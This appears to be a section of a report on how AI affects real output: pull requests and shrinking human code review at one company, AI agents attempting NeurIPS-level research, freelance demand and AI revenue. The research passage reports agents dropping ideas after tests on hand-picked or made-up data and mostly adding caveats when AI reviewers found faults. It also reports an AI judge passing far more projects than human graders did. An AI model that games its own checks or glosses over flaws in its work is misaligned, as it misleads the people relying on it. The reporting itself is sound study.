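### From code to finished software

Studies of software companies can measure AI's effect beyond single tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the product. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

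The company reached that level in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using it with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use.

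The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They cite earlier randomized trials that found developers 21 to 56% faster with AI on isolated tasks, but also the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, which found them 19% slower.

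The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the increase in pull requests didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes contributed more to the increase than routine maintenance did. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

By one of the study's estimates, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. The developers may have needed that long to learn how to work with it, but the models also improved over the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

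The gain also depended on what the developers were working on. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so their age may not be the reason for the difference. Still, a developer's average improvement combines very different gains from different kinds of work.

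Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Output could hardly have risen so fast if the company had insisted on the same careful human review as before. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

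The company therefore got past the slow step by doing less of it. Whether this solved the problem depends on the quality of the code. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss code that is hard to maintain, which may cause trouble only years later.

AI-written code also takes slightly longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That increase is small compared with the doubling of each reviewer's load at He and colleagues' company, so the volume of code seems to be the bigger problem.

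Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A bottleneck after coding, for example in testing or in deciding what to build, could explain this gap, but the gap alone doesn't prove that there is one. If coding is a sixth of what goes into a release and the parts simply add up, 180% more coding also gives 30% more releases. If releases stopped growing while coding kept growing, that would indicate a bottleneck.

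### AI research and laboratory work

AI research is the most important case because of Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

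The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They had other AIs review their drafts over dozens of rounds. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

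Both finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would have made little difference. Better programming wouldn't have helped much either. They lacked the judgment to see that the work wasn't good enough and to start again. This fits the bottleneck account better than any of the other workplace evidence, because one weak ability wasted several strong ones. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

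The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on the same question, so they may have preferred their own approach. A fairer comparison would have given human researchers six days on the questions rather than months. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the study. Stronger models have come out since, and they may have better judgment.

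AI has done much better at research when results are scored numerically. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at training a small language model quickly and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In these tasks the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as a good result, and it can tell immediately whether a change has helped. These experiments are the closest thing to evidence that impact follows peak ability, but someone must first turn the research question into a score.

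Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. Its June 2026 post, *When AI Builds Itself*, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Both can be true because, even if the AI's code took no time, a project would go twice as fast only if coding had taken up at least half the time.

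OpenAI employees used about 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for AI agents as they had six months earlier, and the share of research computing that went to coding assistance grew a hundredfold. The company cautions that these figures don't measure research progress, but they make slow adoption an unlikely reason for any shortfall in that progress at OpenAI.

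In laboratory biology, a person still has to carry out what the model suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Those tests don't show whether a beginner can get the right advice from a model or follow it in the lab. The few earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. The paper describes the largest public randomized trial of the question at the time, but its participants used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much today's models would help.

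### Freelance work and AI companies' revenue

The freelance market suggests that AI can threaten freelancers' work even if it can complete only a sixth of their projects. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, draws on a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. New postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. Upwork told investors that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less.

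The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well inside that range. But writing and translation are much closer to the text tasks in GDPval, on which AI does well. Clients may also accept work worse than a freelancer's if it costs almost nothing, whereas the index counts only work that is at least as good. Other causes, such as a weak economy, could explain part of the fall.

Demand is also moving toward work that involves AI. The same article reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average pay per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending on them rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, a finding that benefits both companies. The larger budgets may be consistent with falling pay, because an AI project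 can cost more than other projects but less than it did a year earlier.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of the measures of output. That growth is good evidence that customers find the products useful or expect to, particularly when they keep paying more after months of use, but it is a poor measure of how much more they produce. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7-fold.

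For Anthropic, that is a twentyfold increase in revenue from those developers. Their employer wasn't necessarily wasting its money, because $856 for 44 pull requests is about $19 each, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. When a useful tool starts out as a tiny part of a firm's costs, spending on it can grow enormously before the tool stops being worth the money. So we can't infer from this kind of revenue growth that output is growing at the same rate.

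Revenue can also understate AI's impact. When a client uses a $20 subscription for a translation that used to cost $200, total spending falls even though the client still gets a translation. Revenue figures then include the freelancer's loss but leave out much of the client's saving.

### Adoption, weak abilities, review and demand

Slow adoption is the most natural explanation for why the economy has changed less than AI scores have. It accounts well for the ten months the software company needed, and it probably matters more in industries where fewer people use AI. But it can't explain the failures on freelance projects or research papers, because in those studies people gave the AI the whole task and all the tools it needed. Weak abilities explain those failures better.

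Human review matters more once an AI can produce large amounts of plausible work. Using a second AI as the reviewer doesn't always help, because the same weakness can limit both the work and the checking of it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models' work. On GPT-5.5's work, the AI judge passed 17.9% of projects, while people passed 6.3%. To detect a fake picture of a bathroom, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model, which is the kind of computer work that the AI being judged had failed at.

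Insufficient demand would produce a different pattern, in which AI can do the work and somebody has checked it, but nobody wants more of it. This could explain part of the gap between coding and releases, since a company doesn't need three times as many products just because code costs less to write. Falling prices for AI-related contracts would also be consistent with weak demand, although lower production costs alone would reduce prices too. To distinguish weak demand from a slow step in production, researchers would need data on finished software that companies chose not to release.

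None of this fits the strictest version of the bottleneck account, in which the weakest ability alone determines how useful a system is. Customers have paid rapidly growing sums for models that remember almost nothing from one week to the next. These models are still useful because people remind them of the context, choose the goal and reject bad work. The weak ability matters most when nobody does this, as in the two research experiments.
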